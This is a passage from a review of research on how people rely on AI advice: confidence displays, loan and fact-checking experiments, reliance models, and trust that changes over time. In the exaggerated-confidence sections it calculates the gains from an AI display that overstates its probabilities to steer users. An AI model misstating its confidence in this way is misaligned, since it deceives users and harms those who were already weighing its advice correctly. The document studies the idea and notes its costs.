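| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, leaving every decision to people is slightly better than using the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, it would lower accuracy by more than three points, because people would overrule the AI too often. Even the best division of cases would improve on the AI alone by less than half a point, because most of the cases left to people are near the edge of the range where they beat the AI.

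These are projections, because nobody judged statements with Sol's help, and they probably overestimate what people would add. People were right 62% of the time when GPT-4o displayed 50%, but GPT-4o couldn't search the web, and a quick search might have settled many of those statements. If Sol's confidence is still near 50% after searching, people will probably find the statement hard too.

Sol may also be more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its disagreements with the official answers and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If this share held for all the disagreements, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%.

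### Why exaggerated confidence needs a different test

V(x) applies only when the displayed probability is calibrated, so it can't predict what happens when a display shows 90% for statements that are true 75% of the time. The fact-checking experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the exaggerated confidence curve that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested.

To predict the effect of exaggeration, a designer needs people's accuracy on true and false statements separately. In the earlier example, V(0.9) is 82%. Suppose that, when people see 90%, they are right about 86% of the true statements and 46% of the false ones:

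0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 46% = 82%

Now the display shows 90% for statements that are true only 75% of the time. If people respond to the figure in the same way, their accuracy is:

0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 46% = 76%

This is better than the 72% they achieve when the display shows the true figure, 75%. But once they learn that a displayed 90% means 75%, they should fall back to 72%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky made a similar calculation with their own data but did not test it on people. The most useful exaggeration would display 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. They calculate that accuracy would be 74.7% if people never adjusted to the exaggeration and 73.3% if people learned what the displayed figures meant, compared with 73.5% for an honest display.

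By these figures, exaggeration would gain 1.2 points at first and lose only 0.2 points after people learned. The eventual loss is small because it comes only from merging cases, which does little harm on this task. But the calculation assumes that people would just reinterpret the figures. If they stopped trusting the AI when they discovered the exaggeration, they could do much worse.

### When a two-way recommendation does better

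In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that hiding most of the detail in an AI's probability can improve decisions. They asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past loan applications. Participants earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that had been repaid on time or denied one that had not. Each person judged ten applications with each of five displays.

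| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 70% | 66.6% |

The message based on 50% beat the full probability by 4 points. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the real advantage could be from about 1 to 7 points. People also decided about 7% faster with this message than with the full probability.

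Showing less information can help. Suppose a cautious specialist approves a loan only if the chance of repayment seems to be at least 70%, and has no useful information beyond what the AI knows. Half of the applications have a 60% chance of repayment and half have a 90% chance. If the AI displays only "above 50%", the specialist knows that such applications have a 75% chance on average and approves them all.

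| AI's probability | Accuracy if the specialist sees it | Accuracy if the message is "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% (denies) | 60% (approves) |
| 90% | 90% (approves) | 90% (approves) |
| Average | 65% | 75% |

This specialist's curve is not convex, because V(0.75) is 75% while the average of V(0.6) and V(0.9) is 65%. Merging the two groups helps because the specialist should approve both. A message based on 70% would merge applications with a 60% chance of repayment, which the specialist should approve, with others that have a 10% chance, which the specialist should reject. This may be why the messages based on 30% and 70% did not help in the experiment.

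#### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from what people knew that the AI did not. The AI had all the facts the loan specialists saw, such as income, loan amount and credit scores. After accounting for the AI's probability, the specialists' own opinions did not help predict repayment, so they would have done best to follow the AI every time. The fact-checkers, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web. When they disagreed with an uncertain AI, they often had a good reason, and pushing them to follow it would have discarded what they had found.

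A second analysis of the fact-checking data supports this explanation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated the best display for a designer who wants people to agree with the AI as often as possible, a goal that makes sense if people know nothing that the AI doesn't. The best display was a two-way signal that divided the AI's probabilities at about 52%, much like the best message in the loan experiment. Based on the same people's responses, showing the full probabilities is better when the goal is accuracy.

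Other differences between the two experiments could also matter. The loan specialists were professionals and read a "Yes" or "No" message, while the fact-checkers always saw a number. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that V may change across displays when people and the AI share as much information as they did in the loan experiment. A better test would use one task and vary only whether people know something the AI doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments in which people have private information.

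#### What a two-way message costs

Even with the best message, the specialists were about 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, which would have been right on 82% of the applications. If people add no information, letting the AI decide is more accurate than any display. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that people must keep the final decision, which lenders often require because of legal liability.

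When specialists could choose their assistance, only 45 chose a two-way message, while 69 chose the full probability and 35 chose no AI. Different people may also need different messages. In simulations using a model fitted to each specialist's decisions, choosing the best of the three thresholds for each person added another 2.5 points. The AEA RCT Registry lists a two-stage experiment with 200–300 loan officers that compares adaptive and non-adaptive versions of an intervention.

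A message with only two possible values has some of the same effect as exaggerated confidence, but without a false figure. "Above 50%" makes an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying look as strong as one with a 95% chance. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) analyses this kind of policy in theory, with AI-assisted lending as one application, and finds that it can improve decisions but sometimes rules out the best possible outcome. For example, a specialist who has learned in an interview that an applicant is about to lose their job should probably deny the loan if the AI's estimate is 55%, but might still approve it at 95%. The specialist can't tell from the message which estimate the AI made.

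## How well the models hold for other people, tasks and times

Designers fit a reliance model to answers that people have already given, then use it to choose what other people will see. How far they can trust it depends on how it has performed outside the data they fitted it to. Researchers can test a model on:

- new answers from the same people whose other answers they used to fit it
- new people answering the same questions
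- new questions of the same kind
- a new task, such as reading X-rays instead of judging loans
- a new AI system, with different accuracy and different errors
- the same people later on, once they know the AI better

The tests below go roughly from easiest to hardest. Many papers set aside a random fifth of all the answers and test the model on those. If 50 people have answered the same 32 questions, almost every answer in that fifth involves a person and a question that also appear in the fitting data, so the test only measures how well the model predicts new answers from the same people to the same questions.

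The table shows which tests researchers have reported for the main models, including two not discussed earlier. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) treats people's decisions as a mixture of several types. The hidden-trust model, from *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), describes how trust changes with experience.

| Model | New answers, same people | New people | New questions | New task | New AI | Later use |
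|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility model | Yes | Yes, in an adapted form | – | – | – | – |
| Cut-off on self-confidence | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shifted weights (diabetes) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Table of switching probabilities | Yes | Compared with a second group | – | – | – | – |
| Threshold model (faces) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Activation-integration | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
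| Accuracy curve V(x) | – | Yes | – | – | Projected only | – |
| Mix and Match | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hidden-trust model | – | Yes | – | – | – | Over 20 questions |

A dash means that the researchers reported no separate test. The entries for the first two models come from later papers that refitted them.

The columns for new questions and new tasks are empty. Nobody seems to have fitted a reliance model to one task and tested its predictions on another. Several researchers have refitted the same formula to a second task, but this shows only that the formula is flexible enough to fit both. A designer who has no data on a new task needs the values fitted on an earlier task to work on the new one. Vodrahalli and colleagues tried their confidence curve in a second country, but with questions from the same sets. They say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

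Researchers can also test the choices they make with a model instead of its predictions. *From Text to Trust* (2025) fitted a model of how people react to analyses written by a language model, then used it to select which analyses to show. In a second randomised experiment, people who saw the selected analyses made significantly more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than people who saw analyses presented in other ways. Designers care most about this result, but it doesn't prove that the model's predictions were right, because in one case a display that always showed 97.5% confidence did as well as a carefully fitted curve.

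### New people

Most reliance models describe one average person, but Mix and Match describes several types of decision-maker. Each type forms a view from the facts of the case, then follows a version of the utility model that averages the person's confidence with the AI's. The types differ in how they judge cases, how bad a wrong answer seems to them and how sensitive they are to differences in value.

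Lu and colleagues fitted the model to existing data from the loan experiment, the diabetes experiment and the income task from Vodrahalli and colleagues. They found three types for loans and two for each of the other tasks. The table shows how many final decisions each method predicted correctly.

| Task | One average utility model | Mix and Match | Best standard machine-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
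| Loans | 61.1% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | 63.3% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Income | 75.8% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

Mix and Match beat the average model on every task, although a standard method did slightly better on two. It also assigned a higher probability to what people did than any other method. But on the income task, the geometric mean of that probability was only 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that made the same predictions but always assigned them a probability of 80.5% would have scored 61%. Mix and Match's probabilities were therefore poorly calibrated on this task, which is a problem for a designer who wants to know how likely people are to accept a recommendation.

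Mix and Match's gain over the average model may come from its inputs rather than its types. Both models used the AI's confidence, but only Mix and Match used the person's own judgment. Lu and colleagues tried two to six types but not one. A version with a single type would show how much the extra types add.

To predict a new decision, Mix and Match finds similar cases in the data and uses the mix of types that fitted them. It does not use the person's earlier answers, so two people who see the same case and recommendation get the same prediction. The published shares, such as 26% and 74% for diabetes, are therefore better read as shares of decisions than of people, although the model's description suggests that it sorts people.

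The descriptions of the types need similar care. Lu and colleagues call the smaller diabetes type more trusting and the larger one more cautious. If the payoffs have the same form as in the loan model, the published values imply these acceptance rates:

| Merged belief that the AI is right | "More trusting" type | "More cautious" type |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 70% | 86% |

The "trusting" type accepts more often when the AI is probably wrong and less often when it is probably right, which looks more like inattention or random choice than trust. The perceived penalty and the sensitivity affect these rates only through a single combined number, so the data can't support the paper's conclusion that people who fear mistakes more are also more sensitive to differences in value.

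#### When a display helps the average user and harms some

Differences between people can still matter a lot to a designer. Suppose everyone is 70% sure of A and the AI recommends B, with a probability of 65% in half of the cases and 80% in the other half. If the people and the AI are both calibrated and their errors are independent, people should keep A in the first half, where B has a 44% chance of being right, and switch to B in the second, where it has a 63% chance.

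Suppose 70% of people give the AI's log-odds half their proper weight, and the other 30% give them full weight. The designer considers doubling the AI's log-odds, which would change a displayed 65% to 78% and a displayed 80% to 94%.

| | Accuracy with the honest display | Accuracy with the exaggerated display |
|---|---|---|
| People who give half weight | 46% | 59% |
| People who give full weight | 59% | 54% |
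| Everyone | 50% | 58% |
| Prediction for one average person | 59% | 59% |

The exaggerated display raises overall accuracy by 8 points, but it lowers accuracy by almost 6 points for people who were already using the advice correctly, because it leads them to switch when they should keep their answer.

The display makes a difference to everyone, but a designer who predicted from the average weight of 0.65 would conclude that it makes none. As the last row shows, a person with that weight would make the right choice with either display.

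A designer could show each person the display that suits them, but would first have to find out which one that is. Biswas and colleagues tested how well they could identify, from a short record, the rule a person uses to update their belief about an AI. They simulated people who followed known rules for ten rounds, then checked how often a standard statistical method picked the right rule. It succeeded 60% of the time for simulated people who never updated, 48% and 40% for two other rules, and 16% or less for the remaining four they list. Telling two very different types of people apart would be easier, but a designer should still expect many mistakes after ten rounds.

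#### Expertise and an AI that withholds advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* found real groups that responded differently to the same design. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good, and the AI's advice was always one of those two. Participants chose an option, saw the advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

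About half of the participants received no advice from the AI on two decisions in the middle of the session. They had read that it would give advice when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. The other participants received advice on every decision. The researchers then measured acceptance on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
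|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Across both groups, acceptance averages about 64% in both conditions, so a model fitted to the average person would predict that withholding advice has no effect. The rise among self-rated experts differed significantly from the change among everyone else (p = 0.016), which is good evidence that the groups respond differently. The 5-point fall among everyone else could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that withholding advice lowers anyone's acceptance.

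Experts often rely less on advice. In this study, people who rated themselves as more expert did so, but the researchers found no such difference when they measured expertise by how often people's first answers were right. A model that includes only a person's accuracy would miss this effect.

The researchers attribute the rise to lower mental effort, because experts found the task about 20% less demanding when the AI sometimes stayed silent. But their own estimates suggest that lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point rise. Participants also rated the effort after they had finished, so those who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as easier.

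### New questions, tasks and AI systems

A model that works for new people may not work for new questions. Suppose 100 people disagree with an AI about the same 100 images and switch to its answer 40% of the time overall. If they all switch on the same 40 images, their data can predict how a new person will respond to those images, but not whether people will switch on a new image. If instead 40 people always switch and 60 never do, the data can predict how each of them will respond to a new image, but not how a new person will. A researcher who knows whether people or questions cause most of the variation can decide which to sample more of.

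In *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior* (JAS stands for "judge-advisor system"), Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026) built models that can be used to answer this question. They started from Tejeda and colleagues' table of switching probabilities, which they think needs refining to explain some unexpected results. They applied their models to Tejeda and colleagues' picture-sorting data and to a new experiment in which analysts with different amounts of experience classified sonar images as mines or harmless objects, with help from two human advisors and one AI.

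They report that fairly simple models can predict people's behaviour and show whether the person or the image matters more, but their abstract does not state which. Extending this research from everyday pictures to specialists is useful because most of the models come from people without relevant training. However, applying a model to both data sets is different from fitting it to the picture data and then using it to predict what the analysts will do.

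#### Whether habits carry over

If people had stable habits, a designer could measure how someone responds to an AI on one task and apply the result to another. The delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides some evidence on whether they do. Biswas and colleagues classified how each person's ratings of the AI changed during each task. "No change" best described 233 of the 656 sequences of ratings. People who fit this category on their other tasks were more likely to fit it again, but many fit it on only one task.

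Questionnaire measures of people's knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not significantly predict who would leave their ratings unchanged. How much the outcome of a trial surprised someone did help predict whether they changed their rating on that trial. For example, someone who expected the AI to be right was more likely to change their rating after a mistake than after a correct answer. These results concern ratings of the AI rather than decisions to accept its advice, but they suggest that a model needs to include what has just happened as well as who the person is.

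Tasks also differ in how well people can check the AI's answer. A fact-checker can search the web, but a loan specialist can't look up whether an applicant will repay. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers have to match AI support to the task and the evidence people have for judging the AI's output. A weight fitted on a task where people can't check the advice may be far too high or too low for a task where they can.

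#### Language models as simulated users

Designers could test new tasks cheaply if language models responded to advice as people do. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared several models with 50 people from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. Those people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, which expressed high, moderate or low certainty, and then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The table shows how often people and two small models relied on the AI for college mathematics.

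| Certainty of the wording | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90.1% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 9.2% | 94.8% |
| Low | 14.6% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

One model almost never relied on the AI and the other almost always did, so neither predicted well how people respond to different wordings. Wang and Hu then tested larger models, using the probability each model assigned to the two choices. The predictions of the best one, Mistral Small, still differed from human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

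Mistral Small also predicted differences between subjects poorly, such as how much more people rely on an AI for mathematics than for law. A designer might have accepted its other errors if it had predicted these differences well. Its average error on them was 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between any subjects gave an error of only 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with new people should give about 3.5. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, put the combinations of subject and wording in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87) but missed the actual rates by 31 points.

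Simulated users may therefore help a designer choose which displays to test on people, even if the simulations can't yet estimate how large an effect will be. Even this is uncertain, because much of the correct ordering comes from the unsurprising fact that people rely more on confident answers. All the models in this study were also fairly small and old. Today's leading models may do much better, but someone would have to compare them with people on several tasks before using them in place of people.

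#### Changing the AI

Replacing the AI can invalidate a fitted model even if the people, questions and display stay the same. In Tejeda and colleagues' experiments, for example, applying the switching probabilities for the weakest classifier to the strongest would underestimate how often people switched.

A new AI also changes which cases lead to disagreement. Suppose an old AI mostly contradicts people on blurred pictures, where they are unsure, and its replacement mostly contradicts them on clear ones. The switch rate would fall even if people followed the same rule as before. To predict this fall, a model would need to include people's confidence in their own answers as well as the AI's confidence. The accuracy curve V(x) carries over only if people are as accurate with the new AI as with the old one at each displayed confidence level.

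### Later in the same person's use

A static model makes the same prediction for the first recommendation as for the hundredth if its inputs, such as the displayed confidence and the person's own confidence, are the same. But over time, people learn about the AI, tire of checking it and get better at the task.

#### Trust as a hidden state

The model by Li, Lu and Yin assumes that a person is always in one of three states, which the researchers call low, medium and high trust. Nobody observes the state directly, but the model infers it from the person's decisions. It is a *hidden Markov model*, meaning that the next state depends on the current one and not on how the person got there. It has three parts:

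1. The person's background and the first case determine how likely they are to start in each state.
2. After each decision, the person may move to another state. The probabilities depend on the new case, whether the AI was right last time and whether the person followed it.
3. The current state, the case and the last result determine how likely the person is to accept the next recommendation.

Suppose people accept 40% of recommendations at low trust, 70% at medium trust and 95% at high trust. The table shows what might happen to someone with medium trust who has just accepted a recommendation. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity the last result affects acceptance only by changing trust.

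| Last recommendation | Moves to low | Stays at medium | Moves to high | Accepts the next recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 55% | 35% | 76% |
| Wrong | 40% | 50% | 10% | 61% |

A static model would give the same prediction in both rows, perhaps 72% if the AI is usually right.

The researchers fitted their model to data from 245 participants, who each predicted whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave a recommendation in every case and was right in 15 of the 20. Participants learned the correct answer straight after each decision. They earned 10 points when right and lost 5 or 20 points when wrong, depending on their group.

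To test the model, the researchers divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's decisions from a model fitted to the other four. The hidden-trust model predicted individual decisions better than all the alternatives, including logistic regression, two more flexible machine-learning methods and an adapted utility model. It also most closely matched how acceptance changed after each kind of result. Its predictions became clearly worse when the researchers removed the last result from either the second or the third part of the model. Removing the facts of the case worsened them less.

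The hidden states may not measure only trust. People in the high-trust state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting advice that turned out to be right than after accepting advice that turned out to be wrong. But people in the low-trust state were also more likely to stay there after accepting right advice, by 19 points. If the states measured trust, right advice should have helped people leave the lowest one. The states may partly reflect other habits, such as switching between accepting and rejecting advice. This doesn't make the predictions worse, but a designer shouldn't assume that people who move into the "high trust" state trust the AI more.

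The chance of staying in the same state was also higher when mistakes had worse consequences, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

This model can't help a designer choose a confidence display, because the AI in the experiment didn't show its confidence. Li and colleagues also warn that the model may not work without immediate feedback. A natural next step, which they suggest, would be to combine the model's hidden states with displayed confidence.

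#### Learning about an advisor without feedback

Many people never find out whether an AI's advice was right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) proposes that people without this feedback judge advice by their own confidence instead. Someone who is sure of an answer concludes that an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, while someone who is only guessing learns little from the disagreement.

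With two possible answers and independent errors, a person who is right with probability *a* and an advisor who is right with probability *b* agree this often:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The table compares a good advisor with a poor one.

| Person's chance of being right | Agreement with an 80% advisor | Agreement with a 60% advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

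When people are guessing, the two advisors agree with them equally often. The advisors' agreement rates differ most on questions people find easy, so people who give these questions more weight can tell the advisors apart sooner.

In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard one of four virtual advisors, and then answered again. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

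Overall, accurate advisors and those with informative confidence had more influence, and the experiment found no significant difference between people with and without feedback. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but even the people without feedback responded to both qualities. People could therefore learn over time whether an AI's displayed confidence is informative, even if they never see a correct answer.

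This method goes wrong when the person and the advisor make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, one advisor was right about 80% of the time but agreed with participants on 60% of questions. Another was right about 60% of the time but agreed with them on 80%. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often the advisor agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy did affect how far they moved their answers, but less than agreement did. Even with feedback, people preferred advisors who agreed with them.

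Agreement from the agreeable but inaccurate advisor should have made participants very slightly less confident. About 70% of their initial answers were right. She agreed with 5.5 of every 7 right answers and 2.5 of every 3 wrong ones, so participants were right 69% of the time when she agreed (5.5 of 8) and 75% of the time when she disagreed (1.5 of 2).

These advisors had human faces and voices, so people might judge an AI differently. But the results support the assumption in Amin, Yin and Khanna's model that people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. They also mean that reliance can rise over time even if the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. If an AI makes the same mistakes as its users and they get no feedback, they may trust it more each week. A static model fitted in the first week would not predict this increase.

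#### Reliance can fall when the advice is good

In the abstention experiment, people who rated their expertise highly became less willing to accept advice as the session went on if the AI advised them every time. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance went from 60.6% to 67.2%. The advice was always right and nobody received feedback, so bad results can't explain the fall.

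The fall in reliance is based on a small number of answers and is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for the gap between the two groups after some participants had experienced the AI withholding advice (p = 0.013). If reliance can change this much over eight questions, a model fitted to a short experiment could be badly wrong about someone who uses an AI every day.

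#### People also get better at the task

Advice can improve people's own judgment as well as their final answers. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested whether advice on one question makes people's initial estimates more accurate on later ones. In their first experiment, students estimated distances between pairs of European capitals. After ten questions without advice, they answered 20 more. On those, one group received advice from the same earlier participant each time, another from a different one each time, and a third received none.

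Someone whose estimates are usually well above the advice may realise that they overestimate distances in general, and start lower next time. Across three experiments, people's initial estimates improved, particularly when the advice was good. This happened even when people weren't told how accurate the advisor was.

Learning from an AI changes how much weight its advice deserves. Suppose a person's typical error is 12 units, an AI's is 8, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.69. If the person learns from the AI and their typical error falls to 9, the best weight falls to 0.56. A display designed to make beginners rely more on the AI could then make them rely on it too much. Learning from the AI may also make the person's errors more like the AI's, which reduces the benefit of combining their estimates.

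Over time, a static model may therefore mispredict what people will do, and the display that was best for them at the start may no longer be best even if they still respond to it in the same way.

#### Adapting to the person's current trust

One way to deal with these changes is to measure trust during use and adjust the AI's behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with people who answered questions with help from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The AI gave reasons for its recommendation when someone's trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high.

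| Current trust | Error | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Rejecting right advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Accepting wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Each condition had only 30 participants, so these figures are rough. The method also changed the explanations rather than the displayed confidence. But it reduced both kinds of error, and it doesn't need a model that predicts months of behaviour, because the system can keep asking people how much they trust it.
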